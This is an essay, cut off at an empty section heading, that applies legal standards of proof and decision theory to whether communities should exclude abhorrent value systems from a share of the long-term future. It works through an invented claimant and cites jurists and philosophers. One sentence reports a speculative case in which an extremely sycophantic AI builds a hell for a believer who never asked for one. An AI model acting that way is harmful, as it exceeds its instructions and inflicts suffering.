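# Error costs and standards of proof as models for deciding which value systems to exclude from the long-term future

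## What is decided when a value system is excluded?

Courts, doctors and statisticians regularly have to act before they know the truth. A court may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and a doctor may treat a healthy patient or send a sick one home. Under one long-standing approach, the worse it is to act wrongly, compared with wrongly holding back, the surer the decision-maker should be before acting.

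Philosophers who think about the very long-term future have considered a similar decision. If different communities divide the resources of the reachable universe, some may hold values so abhorrent that the others want to refuse them a share. Nobody will be certain which communities those are. Wrongly excluding a community would be a grave injustice, and wrongly admitting one could be catastrophic. Whether the courts' way of weighing errors can guide this decision depends first on what exactly is being decided.

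### A universe to divide

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect very advanced AI to make the people who decide society's course millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Much of that wealth would lie in space. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that roughly twenty billion galaxies are within reach, a figure Joe Carlsmith also uses in *Being nicer than Clippy*.

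Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such abundance would lead people to agree on how to use it. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, largely because these serve almost any aim. Once everybody has plenty of them, people would start to allocate resources according to their ultimate aims, on which they may not agree. Someone who wants the most intense pleasure possible and someone who wants people's preferences fulfilled would both begin by curing the easily curable diseases, but would then build quite different worlds. Further reflection might widen the gap, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions get farther apart the longer they walk.

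People with lasting moral disagreements can still cooperate. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of its examples, a vegetarian starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty, and in return her friend, who cares about poverty but thinks animals do not matter morally, gives up meat. Both think the trade makes the world better.

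Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the same thing on a cosmic scale. Suppose that most people want a fairly familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy they can reach. By Ord's figure, the utilitarians get some twenty billion galaxies and the majority gets one. Yet both sides get nearly everything they wanted, because one galaxy has room for the majority's utopia and the utilitarians lose very little by giving it up. Such bargains are harder when both sides want as many resources as possible and each wants to use them in its own highly specific way.

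In both examples, neither party much minds what the other does with its part of the deal. The majority may think that the utilitarians waste their galaxies, but it can tolerate the waste. If the group asking for the distant galaxies wanted them for torture, its neighbours would be helping to bring that torture about by agreeing, even if no group threatened another. Ord concedes that a moral trade can make things worse according to people outside it, or according to the correct moral view if there is one, but he thinks trade is unlikely to do harm overall. He may well be right about trade in general, but that doesn't show that trading with a particular group would be safe.

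The question of how to treat agents with alien values predates this scenario. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with differing values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Carlsmith took up the question in January 2024 in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, and he called such questions old in its introduction. He argued that a difference in values is not enough by itself to justify shutting anyone out, but allowed that some differences are enough.

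### The decision and its two errors

In this report, a value system is a set of ultimate aims and moral convictions, held by a person, a community or an artificial agent, that would guide how resources are used. A claimant is anyone or anything that seeks a share of the long-term future in order to realise a value system. Exclusion means refusing a claimant any share of resources or influence because of its values. A value system is abhorrent if the claimant would use its share in ways too terrible to tolerate.

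Exclusion is the most extreme option. The other communities could also grant a share with conditions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a study David Althaus posted in February 2026, mentions arrangements that give many groups a voice while limiting the outcomes they may bring about. But somebody would have to enforce the conditions, perhaps across great distances and for a very long time. Where nobody can, the only options are to admit or exclude, and the legal comparison fits that choice best.

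Suppose that an invented claimant, Community K, asks for one percent of the reachable galaxies, or about two hundred million on Ord's figure. K believes that suffering imposed as punishment is good in itself. Given the evidence, there is a 30% chance that K would create minds in order to punish them once it had its share. Otherwise, K would keep its doctrine but use its galaxies in ways its neighbours could tolerate.

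*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics who held only one percent of the accessible universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The same passage warns against insisting that fanatics lose all power at any cost, because doing so would itself risk conflict.

The other communities can admit or exclude K, and K's value system is either abhorrent or not. This gives four outcomes, each with a counterpart in a criminal trial.

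| | The value system is abhorrent | The value system is not abhorrent |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclude** | Correct exclusion (a court convicts a guilty person) | Wrongful exclusion, the false positive (a court convicts an innocent person) |
| **Admit** | Wrongful inclusion, the false negative (a court acquits a guilty person) | Correct admission (a court acquits an innocent person) |

Wrongly excluding K harms K and anyone who would have gained by trading with it, whereas wrongly including K harms minds that do not yet exist when the others make the decision. Forethought makes the general point that much past moral progress came about because wronged groups protested, organised and argued on their own behalf, which people who do not yet exist cannot do. K can argue against its own exclusion, but someone else would have to speak for its possible victims.

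In law, the standard of proof is how strongly a claim must be supported before a decision-maker may act on it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if that standard is not met. A presumption is the decision that stands until someone meets the burden of proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that criminal law presumes the accused innocent and requires the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts decline to put a number on that standard, though writers often assume a probability of 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion. On the usual probabilistic reading, a civil claimant only needs to show a probability above 0.5.

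Community K illustrates why it is useful to keep these terms separate. If those who want to exclude K carry the burden, a 30% probability that K is harmful falls short even of the civil standard, and K receives its galaxies. If K has to show that it is harmless, the 70% probability that it is meets the civil standard but falls well short of the figures that writers use for the criminal one. So K can be admitted or excluded on the same evidence, depending on who carries the burden and which standard applies. Courts developed their standards for disputes between people living under one legal system, and it is an open question whether any of them suits a claimant like K.

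### Three claims in one accusation

Someone who calls K's value system too abhorrent to include is claiming that K really holds those values, that K would use the resources it received to act on them, and that acting on them would be intolerable. These three claims are easy to conflate, but each needs its own support, since good evidence for one may barely support the others.

Even the claim about values is harder to establish than it looks. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in six countries that asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The analysis covers the 1,084 of 3,082 respondents who met its inclusion criteria. It classes respondents as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that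 at least 1% of humanity deserves it. They made up 11–14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These figures show that some people endorse K's doctrine when surveyed, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone deeply values. The respondents came from online panels and answered abstract hypothetical questions, and many contradicted themselves from one question to the next. A community's values are harder still to establish, because its members may not all mean the same thing by their shared creed. According to the study, fanatical movements contain true believers, people who conform under pressure, and opportunists.

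Even if K is undoubtedly sincere, it does not follow that K would build a hell. Hell is central to Christianity and Islam, which together have more than four billion followers, but according to the study, most believers would probably see a human attempt to build one as blasphemy, because judgement belongs to God alone. An observer who reasoned from "they believe that eternal punishment is just" to "they would inflict it if they could" would then be wrong about most of them. The study also describes a speculative case in which an extremely sycophantic AI builds a hell to make a believer's scriptures come true, though the believer never asked for one. The AI's conduct would be intolerable, but the believer's intentions would be a poor guide to it.

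K itself may not know what it would do. Ord describes a smaller version of this problem in moral trade. The vegetarian has to trust that her friend would not have given up meat anyway, and even the friend cannot be sure of that. If people are unsure what they would have done about their own diet, a community's assurances about what it would do with two hundred million galaxies deserve some caution, even if they are honest.

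The claim that K's conduct would be intolerable is of a different kind, because facts about K's plans cannot establish it without a moral premise. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to spend their own resources on making paperclips. If the sect came to control most of the galaxies by entirely fair means, he would regard the result as a catastrophic waste, but he would not put its members in the same class as people who want to murder everyone, sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers, or people who demand to own suffering slaves. On this view, "worthless" and "intolerable" are different verdicts, and only the second comes close to justifying exclusion. Carlsmith admits that drawing the line takes work, and that whoever draws it probably has to rely on specifically human values and is not neutral.

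K's case is intolerable on most moral views, though its premise is more familiar than it may sound. Retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that their suffering is good in itself, influences most people's intuitions about punishment to some degree. It usually stays in bounds because people want to punish only a small number of serious wrongdoers, and not without limit. A retributivist also has a further reason to condemn what K might do, since punishment on that view must be deserved, and it is hard to see what a mind could have done to deserve punishment if K created it for that purpose.

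A criminal trial, by contrast, mainly concerns a past act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on trial for killing his wife, where the prosecution presents evidence that he was having an affair. The affair matters because it may help explain a death that has already happened. Deciding about K is more like asking whether an unfaithful husband will one day kill. What the accused wanted or intended can matter a great deal in a criminal trial, but it is tied to something the accused did. The jury also doesn't have to answer most of the moral question, because the law has already settled that murder is a crime. The body that judges K would have no past act to examine, and it might have to decide what is intolerable while also deciding what K is likely to do.

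The worked example simplifies this by assuming that K's doctrine is sincere and that punishing minds created for that purpose is intolerable. The only doubt is then about K's conduct, so 30% is also the probability that K's value system is abhorrent. If the judges were only 90% sure that such punishment is intolerable, the probability would fall to 27%. If they were also only 80% sure that K is sincere, and thought an insincere K harmless, it would fall to about 22%.

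### What makes a verdict an error

An error in the table is, provisionally, a verdict that full information and sound moral judgement would reverse. Some philosophers dispute this definition because they deny that moral verdicts can be mistaken in the way that factual ones can. Under this definition, the judges can err by being wrong about what K would do, or by predicting it correctly but misjudging whether K is tolerable.

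An error in this sense need not be anyone's fault. Suppose the other communities weigh the evidence carefully and admit K, and K then starts punishing the minds it has created. They have made an error, even if admitting K was the most reasonable choice at the time. A jury that convicts an innocent person on strong evidence has also made an error without being at fault.

After a conviction, new evidence about the crime sometimes clears the prisoner. But if the others exclude K, it never receives its galaxies, so nobody sees what it would have done with them. A wrongful inclusion would at least leave evidence, if anyone were able to look for it.

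## How do the costs of mistakes set a threshold?

The other communities think Community K is 70% likely to be harmless. If they only wanted to be right as often as possible, they would admit it, just as a court that cared only about accuracy would convict anyone who was more likely guilty than not. Criminal courts require stronger proof because they consider it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, compares setting a standard of proof to choosing a fishing net. If a fisherman can sell only red snapper, a fine net will catch nearly all of them along with many fish he doesn't want, while a coarse net will let the other fish through but also lose some snapper. The right net depends on what a snapper is worth and what an unwanted fish costs him.

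Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, expresses this kind of comparison as a number. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied it to trials in 1968, and Alan Cullison independently developed the same approach at about the same time.

### Counting only the mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a claimant's value system is abhorrent. Let *x* be the cost of wrongful exclusion and *y* the cost of wrongful inclusion, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

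Excluding the claimant is a mistake only if its value system is not abhorrent, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of excluding is the cost of that mistake multiplied by its probability, or (1 − *p*)*x*. Admitting the claimant is a mistake only if its value system is abhorrent, so the expected cost of admitting is *py*. Exclusion is the better choice when admitting has the higher expected cost:

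*py* > (1 − *p*)*x*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*x* + *y*) > *x*, and therefore:

*p* > *x* / (*x* + *y*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Dividing its top and bottom by *y*, and writing *C* for the cost ratio *x*/*y*, gives a simpler form:

threshold = *C* / (1 + *C*)

At this probability the two options are equally good, and above it exclusion is better. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* give Kaplan's version of the threshold as 1 / (1 + Dg/Di). Here Di stands for how bad a false conviction is, and Dg for how bad a false acquittal is. This is the same formula, since Di/Dg is the cost ratio.

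| Cost ratio (wrongful exclusion to wrongful inclusion) | Threshold | Community K, at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 91% | Admit |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Admit |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | Exclude |

Lawyers usually take the ten-to-one figure from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, and the resulting 91% threshold is close to what writers often assume for the criminal standard. Equal costs give the 50% threshold of the civil standard, and the MIT notes suggest why the costs might be closer to equal in civil cases. Once somebody has suffered a loss, either the person suing or the person sued has to bear it, whereas a criminal court that doubts the evidence can punish nobody.

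If wrongful exclusion costs 10 units and wrongful inclusion costs 1, excluding K has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 = 7 units and admitting it 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so K should be admitted. If the costs are reversed, excluding K has an expected cost of 0.7 units and admitting it 3, so K should be excluded. Two judges could therefore agree on every fact about K and still reach opposite verdicts because they assign different costs to the two mistakes. Further doubts could lower the probability that K should be excluded from 30% to about 22%, but this would change neither verdict.

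The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If K asked for two percent of the reachable galaxies instead of one, and this made both mistakes twice as bad, the threshold would stay the same. The scale of the decision therefore affects how readily we should exclude a value system only if the cost of one mistake grows by a larger factor than the cost of the other as the share increases.

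The judges also don't need to be utilitarians to use this calculation. The MIT notes stress that Kaplan's approach uses "utility" in a very broad sense, so a judge can count the injustice of a mistake among its costs as well as the suffering it causes. But the approach does require the judge to put all these costs on one numerical scale and compare what happens to different people. In K's case, the judge would have to weigh a community's loss of its future against the suffering of minds that do not yet exist, which would be very hard for anyone.

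### Counting the correct decisions too

Correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. Convicting a guilty person, for example, may prevent further crimes but requires paying for their imprisonment. Several critics of Kaplan's formula therefore argued that the calculation should include all four possible outcomes. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) credits the fuller formula to the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who wrote about it in 1971.

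Write U for the value, or utility, of an outcome. U_TP is the value of a correct exclusion (a true positive), U_FP that of a wrongful exclusion (a false positive), U_FN that of a wrongful inclusion (a false negative) and U_TN that of a correct admission (a true negative). Each option then has an expected value:

Excluding: *p* × U_TP + (1 − *p*) × U_FP

Admitting: *p* × U_FN + (1 − *p*) × U_TN

Exclusion is the better choice when its expected value is higher. With the terms in *p* on the left and the terms in 1 − *p* on the right, that condition becomes:

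*p* × (U_TP − U_FN) > (1 − *p*) × (U_TN − U_FP)

This has the same shape as the inequality for errors alone, except that differences now stand where the two costs stood. Solving for *p* as before gives:

threshold = (U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TN − U_FP) + (U_TP − U_FN)]

Writing about reasonable doubt in 2002, Erik Lillquist offered values for the four outcomes of a criminal trial. He gave a true acquittal 0, because he assumed that it brings neither gain nor loss, and a true conviction 1, as the best possible outcome. A false acquittal gets −1, because its harm is that society misses out on a true conviction. A false conviction is ten times worse, at −10. The difference between a true acquittal and a false conviction is 10, and the difference between a true conviction and a false acquittal is 2, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 2), or 83%. The errors-only formula would have given 91%.

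As well as producing the gap between 83% and 91%, the four-outcome formula undermines the ten-to-one ratio itself. The problem with the ratio becomes clear if we subtract 10 from each of Lillquist's values.

| | Lillquist's values | The same values minus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True acquittal | 0 | −10 |
| True conviction | 1 | −9 |
| False acquittal | −1 | −11 |
| False conviction | −10 | −20 |
| Ratio of the two errors | 10 to 1 | about 1.8 to 1 |
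| Threshold from all four outcomes | 83% | 83% |

Both columns represent the same preferences. The differences in value between outcomes are the same in each, and so is the threshold. But in the second column a false conviction is no longer ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and putting the new figures for the two errors into the errors-only formula would give 65% instead of 91%.

Utilities, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, have no natural zero. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as warm as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale. Similarly, "ten times as bad" means little until we say what the badness is measured from. The threshold depends on a ratio of differences: how much worse a false conviction is than a true acquittal, divided by how much worse a false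 acquittal is than a true conviction. With Lillquist's values that ratio is 10 to 2, so his cost ratio is really five to one.

Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, call Blackstone's ratio unintelligible when applied to utilities. They surveyed proposals that all made a false conviction ten times worse than a false acquittal but valued correct verdicts differently. According to Jellema, the resulting thresholds for conviction ran from 55% to 95%, and Laudan and Saunders thought that some plausible values would give a threshold below 50%.

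Keeping Lillquist's other three values and changing only the value of a true conviction is enough to produce such a spread. If a true conviction is worth −0.5, perhaps because prison is expensive and does little good, the threshold is about 95%. At 7 it is about 56%, and at 10 it is about 48%. People with any of these values could sincerely say that convicting the innocent is ten times worse than acquitting the guilty. As Laudan and Saunders point out, there is therefore no theoretical reason to expect every plausible set of values to give a very high standard of proof.

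They also proposed a better question for judges and jurors than how bad each error is. We could ask how much they would pay to turn a false conviction into a true acquittal, and how much to turn a false acquittal into a true conviction. Each answer is already a difference in value between the wrong outcome and the right one. In K's case, the other communities would have to say what they would give up to undo a wrongful exclusion, and what they would give up to undo a wrongful inclusion.

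### When can the correct decisions be ignored?

Many writers still consider only the two errors because doing so is much simpler. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2018), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, propose the standard of proof that minimises the expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals. To estimate those costs, they use the ratios that American judges have endorsed. This works if the judges were comparing each error with the correct verdict, but a judge who says "ten to one" may well have been thinking only about how terrible a false conviction is.

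Ignoring the value of correct decisions is harmless if they are equally good. Jellema's example is whether to take an umbrella. Taking it when it rains and leaving it at home when it doesn't are about equally satisfactory, so only the errors of getting wet or carrying it for nothing matter. Likewise, if a correct exclusion and a correct admission are worth the same, we can set that value to zero, and the four-outcome formula reduces to Kaplan's.

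Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, discussed trials in terms of regret, which gives one reason to treat a correct conviction and a correct acquittal as equally good. On Jellema's account of the argument, the values in the calculation represent how much regret a decision-maker should feel afterwards. An ideal juror has nothing to regret after a correct verdict, so both correct verdicts get a value of zero.

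In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) argue that the harm to people whom American courts lock up before trial to prevent crimes must count in full. They accept that a court may disregard the harm that punishment does to a guilty person, who at least in theory deserves it. But a person in preventive detention hasn't been found guilty of anything, and even when the detention does prevent a crime, the state has sacrificed that person's welfare for the public good.

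Their reply also applies to K, which has done nothing yet. A correct admission is worth 0 here, a wrongful exclusion −1 and a wrongful inclusion −3. If a correct exclusion is also worth 0, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 25%, and the others should exclude K. But exclusion deprives K of its two hundred million galaxies whether or not K is abhorrent. If that loss counts in full even when K is abhorrent, a correct exclusion is worth −1 too. The threshold then rises to 1/(1 + 2) = 33%, and the others should give K its share.

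A community that would use its galaxies for torture may have no claim to them, and so may lose nothing that should count. But this is a substantive moral view about K, so it needs its own defence and should not be assumed for simplicity.

Jellema's own example is a fictional institution that holds repeat violent offenders for up to two years. Leaving a harmless person free has a value of 0, detaining a dangerous one −0.35, detaining a harmless one −0.7 and leaving a dangerous one free −1. Detaining a dangerous person has a negative value even though it prevents a crime, because the harm of that crime already counts against leaving the person free and shouldn't be counted again as a benefit of detention. Using all four values gives a threshold of about 52%, while using only the two errors gives 41%. Someone with a 45% chance of committing another violent crime would therefore go free under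 the first calculation but be detained under the second.

Both correct decisions can be set to zero without losing this information if their costs and benefits are moved to the matching errors. In K's case, a wrongful inclusion has the value −3, but it spares K the loss of 1 that a correct exclusion would have imposed, so its net cost is 2. With a cost of 1 for wrongful exclusion, the errors-only formula again gives 33%.

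Jellema defends this method for preventive sanctions, but Laudan and Saunders rejected it for ordinary criminal trials. They argued that a true acquittal, like a false one, gives nobody their just deserts. Capturing this would mean valuing a true acquittal below a true conviction, so the two could not both be zero.

That objection applies to ranking all four outcomes, but setting a threshold doesn't require such a ranking. A court cannot choose whether the accused is guilty, so it never chooses between a true acquittal and a true conviction. If the accused is guilty, it chooses between a true conviction and a false acquittal, and if the accused is innocent, between a true acquittal and a false conviction. Only the difference in value within each pair enters the formula, so the method seems to work for past crimes as well. The cost of each mistake in the ratio must therefore be measured against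 the correct decision in the same circumstances. C/(1 + C) then gives the same threshold as the four-outcome formula.

### What the formula assumes

Both formulas assume that each correct decision is better than the matching error. Excluding an abhorrent claimant must be better than admitting it, and admitting a harmless one must be better than excluding it. This assumption is obvious in a criminal court, but some moral views reject it when the decision is whether to exclude a value system.

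Suppose a judge thinks it is always wrong to exclude a claimant, even an abhorrent one. Say that U_TP − U_FN is −3 and U_TN − U_FP is 1. Excluding is then worse than admitting at every probability that the claimant is abhorrent, including certainty. The formula still gives 1/(1 − 3), or −50%. Anyone who read this as a very low threshold would exclude every claimant, even though the judge thinks none should be excluded.

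## Is Blackstone's ratio a good guide to those costs?

The threshold formula requires a cost ratio. The best-known candidate comes from Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Scholars still start from this sentence when they discuss rules of evidence. *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (*Journal of Theoretical Politics*, 2025) is a recent example. If the same ratio suited value systems, the other communities would admit K.

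### Why ten?

Other authorities chose very different numbers. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997), a humorous but heavily footnoted survey, collects dozens of them. The table treats some of them as cost ratios and gives the threshold each would imply.

| | Guilty people who may escape, per innocent person | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Moses Maimonides, 12th century | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Benjamin Franklin, 1785 | 100 | 99% |
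| John Fortescue, 1471 | 20 | 95% |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | 91% |
| Matthew Hale, 17th century | 5 | 83% |
| Voltaire, English translation of 1749 | 2 | 67% |
| Voltaire, French original | 1 | 50% |
| Otto von Bismarck (attributed) | 1/10 | 9% |

Some of these figures were never meant as estimates. The "two" often credited to Voltaire comes from his translator. In the French, Voltaire says only that it is better to risk saving a guilty man than to condemn an innocent one. Maimonides wanted courts to execute people only on absolute certainty, because he feared that any lower standard would keep falling until judges convicted on a whim. American courts haven't agreed on a number. In Volokh's survey, Florida's courts had endorsed 1, Utah's 10 and Oklahoma's 100.

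The philosopher Jeremy Bentham complained that writers were competing for public applause by raising the number of guilty people they would free to spare one innocent, from ten to a hundred to a thousand. The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen compared Blackstone's maxim to giving soldiers bad guns so that they would miss ten enemies rather than hit one friend. He thought everything depended on what the guilty had been doing. This is a serious problem for using a single ratio for all claimants, since abhorrent value systems could differ enormously in how much harm they would do.

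Hale's reasons are more instructive than his number. He knew of two murder cases in which the supposed victim turned up alive after the execution. He also admitted that many witches escaped under his doctrine because direct evidence of witchcraft was hard to find. So a demanding standard protected some people from a charge that was always false, even though Hale believed witchcraft was real. Such a standard might protect K in the same way if K's judges were wrong about what is intolerable.

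### Costs and frequencies

Blackstone's sentence could mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, which is a ratio of costs. It could also mean that a good system produces ten false acquittals for every false conviction, which is a ratio of errors. DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that the first ratio does not determine the second. Many writers have assumed that it does, and therefore that a court with a 91% threshold will produce ten false acquittals for every false conviction.

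Suppose that 1,000 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty. A court with a 91% threshold convicts them all, making about 50 false convictions and no false acquittals. If another 1,000 defendants are each 85% likely to be guilty, the same court acquits them all, making about 850 false acquittals and no false convictions. As DeKay points out, a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent.

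Yet if a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the court decided correctly both times. If each false acquittal counts as one unit, the error cost of convicting the first group is 50 × 10 = 500 units, whereas the error cost of acquitting it would have been 950. For the second group, the error cost of acquitting is 850 units, whereas the error cost of convicting would have been 150 × 10 = 1,500.

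Now suppose the court insists on ten false acquittals for every false conviction in the first group. It would have to acquit about 345 of the 1,000 defendants, even though the evidence against them is as strong as it is against the rest. It would free about 328 guilty people and still convict about 33 innocent ones, at a total cost of about 655 units instead of 500. DeKay concludes that the mistake is to want a particular ratio of errors, and that there is nothing wrong with probability thresholds.

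Blackstone's ratio is sometimes impossible to achieve. Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, credits Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan with noticing that there may not be enough guilty people to acquit. If a court convicts 700 of 1,000 defendants and 5% of those convictions are false, it has convicted 35 innocent people. The ten-to-one ratio would then require 350 false acquittals, but the court has acquitted only 300 people in total.

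The judges in K's case should therefore ignore the frequency reading. Otherwise, they might have to admit ten abhorrent claimants to make up for each harmless one they excluded, which nobody could want. The cost reading at least addresses the right question, how much worse one error is than the other, but "ten times as bad" still needs a baseline.

Some scholars think Blackstone had no quantity in mind. Michael Risinger, a legal scholar quoted in Cullerne Bown's *Blackstone's Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence*, takes him to mean only that convicting an innocent person is morally much worse than acquitting a person guilty of the same crime. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, similarly treats the ratio as shorthand for the principle that the law should reduce false convictions even if doing so causes more errors overall. Most lawyers probably use the ratio this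 way, but it then gives K's judges no number to work with.

### Laudan's count of victims

Laudan, a philosopher of science who turned to criminal law, wanted to replace Blackstone's number with data. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), he proposed comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with the risk of becoming the victim of someone the courts had falsely acquitted.

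In *The Law's Flaws* (2016), Laudan estimated the harms of false convictions and false acquittals for violent crime in the United States. According to Walen's (2017) review of the book, he put the yearly risk of being falsely convicted at 1 in 22,700 and the yearly risk of falling victim to a wrongly released violent felon at 1 in 2,300, which is about ten times higher. Laudan also estimated that false acquittals and dropped cases do 4.7 times as much harm in total as false convictions.

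Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, explains how Laudan compared the harm of a single error of each kind. A guilty person who goes free commits 1.2 further violent crimes on average. A false conviction causes 2.2 harms, one to the innocent prisoner and 1.2 through the real offender, still at large. These figures give a standard of proof of 2.2/(2.2 + 1.2), or 65%, which Laudan favours for violent crimes in his book. He later proposed lowering the standard only for repeat offenders.

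Laudan also considered what would happen if courts required slightly stronger proof to convict. He assumed that about 3% of people convicted of violent felonies are innocent, or about 32 guilty people for every innocent one. By his estimate, raising that ratio to 40 to 1 could spare 1,000 innocent defendants but would free 40,000 guilty ones. This would prevent about 2,000 harms and cause 48,000.

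This estimate looks much too high. The ratio of 32 to 1 covers everyone convicted, including people against whom the evidence is overwhelming. A slightly stricter standard would free only the people whom courts had barely convicted. If the current standard is 90% and jurors judge probabilities accurately, about nine in ten of those people are guilty, so sparing one innocent person would free about nine guilty people, not forty. On Laudan's other assumptions, the stricter standard would still do more harm than good, because those nine would commit about eleven crimes, while sparing the innocent person prevents 2.2 harms. His argument still supports a lower standard, but the gain per defendant is far smaller than he suggests.

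The 65% figure is more fragile, because it depends on which harms Laudan counts. The real offender's 1.2 crimes count against the false conviction only if an acquittal would have led the police to the real offender. If the offender stays free either way, convicting the innocent defendant does only one more harm than acquitting them, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1.2), or 45%.

Counting the harm of prison to guilty people raises the threshold. Laudan told Walen that he counts this harm equally for guilty and innocent prisoners, but the calculations above include only innocent victims. If a correct conviction also causes one harm, a false acquittal is only 0.2 harms worse. Assuming again that the real offender stays free either way, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. The same crime figures can therefore support thresholds as far apart as 45% and 83%.

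### How many guilty people go free?

The crime figures are themselves doubtful. Laudan estimated the number of false acquittals in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*. About 232,000 people arrested for violent crimes in the United States in 2008 were not convicted of them. About 15,000 of these people were acquitted at trial, and Laudan assumed that three-quarters of those acquitted were guilty. He based this partly on Scotland, where juries could choose between "not guilty" and "not proven", and 71% of acquittals in homicide cases were "not proven". He also used an American study in which, by his calculation, judges regarded about 85% of acquittals as close cases.

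Prosecutors or judges dropped the charges against the other 217,000. Laudan estimated that they did so in 56% of cases for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence, and that two-thirds of those defendants were guilty. His estimates add about 81,000 guilty people, for a total of about 93,000, or 40% of everyone released.

Findley replies that nobody can check such estimates. New evidence sometimes exposes a false conviction, but American law forbids retrying people after an acquittal, so false acquittals almost never come to light. A judge's opinion that a case was close also does not show that the defendant was guilty. In nearly all known exonerations, the evidence had once convinced the prosecutor, the judge and the jury.

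In *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, Dei Vecchi sees a tension between Laudan's argument that "beyond reasonable doubt" is too subjective to be a genuine standard of proof and his complaint that it demands so much evidence that guilty people go free. Dei Vecchi adds that even if Laudan's numbers were right, Laudan has given no good reason to attribute the errors to this standard or any other.

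Laudan's own breakdown strengthens that objection. About 81,000 of his 93,000 guilty people went free for reasons he treats as unrelated to the evidence, such as a shortage of staff in the prosecutor's office. A lower standard of proof at trial would do little to convict them. The risk of 1 in 2,300 may therefore be better evidence of how prosecutors' offices work than of how sure juries ought to be.

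Walen accepts Laudan's figures as broadly reliable but finds mistakes in them. For example, Laudan gives a total of 595,000 arrests for violent crime, but his figures for the separate crimes add up to 504,000. He also reasons as if 1.7 million violent crimes meant 1.7 million offenders, although most offenders probably commit more than one.

The rate of false convictions is disputed too. Laudan's 3% is a rounded-down average of several estimates, including those from Samuel Gross and colleagues' 2014 study of false death sentences and from Risinger, who found a rate of 3.3% to 5% in capital rape-murder cases. Risinger warned against applying his figure to other crimes, because the rate probably varies a great deal between kinds of case. A law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *How often are innocent persons convicted?*, puts the rate between 0.016% and 0.062%. At that rate there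 would be at least 1,600 guilty people in prison for every innocent one, compared with 32 at Laudan's rate.

### Punishment and prevention

Better data would not settle the matter for everyone, because some hold the state more responsible for harm it inflicts directly than for harm it fails to prevent. Risinger (2010) appeals to a long tradition of thinking this way in *Tragic Consequences of Deadly Dilemmas*, a reply to Allen and Laudan that Findley quotes. On this view, a false conviction is worse than an equally harmful crime by someone a court wrongly released. Walen thinks causing harm is only slightly worse than allowing it, so for him Laudan's figures still count against the current standard.

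Walen's main objection is that criminal punishment exists to hold people to account for what they have done, and may not be used just to confine dangerous people. If a court lowered its standard of proof to protect the public, it could declare people guilty on weak evidence because locking them up was useful. In his 2015 article, Walen compares desert to a switch. Until a court has established that someone deserves punishment, preventing crime gives it no reason to convict. He concludes that the standard of proof should depend only on how the value of giving the guilty what they deserve compares with the harm of punishing the innocent. He thinks this supports a high standard, though not the highest possible one.

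This argument gives K little protection, because the other communities would exclude K to prevent future suffering, not to punish it. Laudan's approach may therefore suit their decision better than it suits a criminal trial, even if his figures for trials are wrong. Risinger's argument is also harder to apply here. Excluding K would harm it directly, but giving two hundred million galaxies to a community that then used them for torture would help cause harm, not just fail to prevent it.

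### When people respond to the standard

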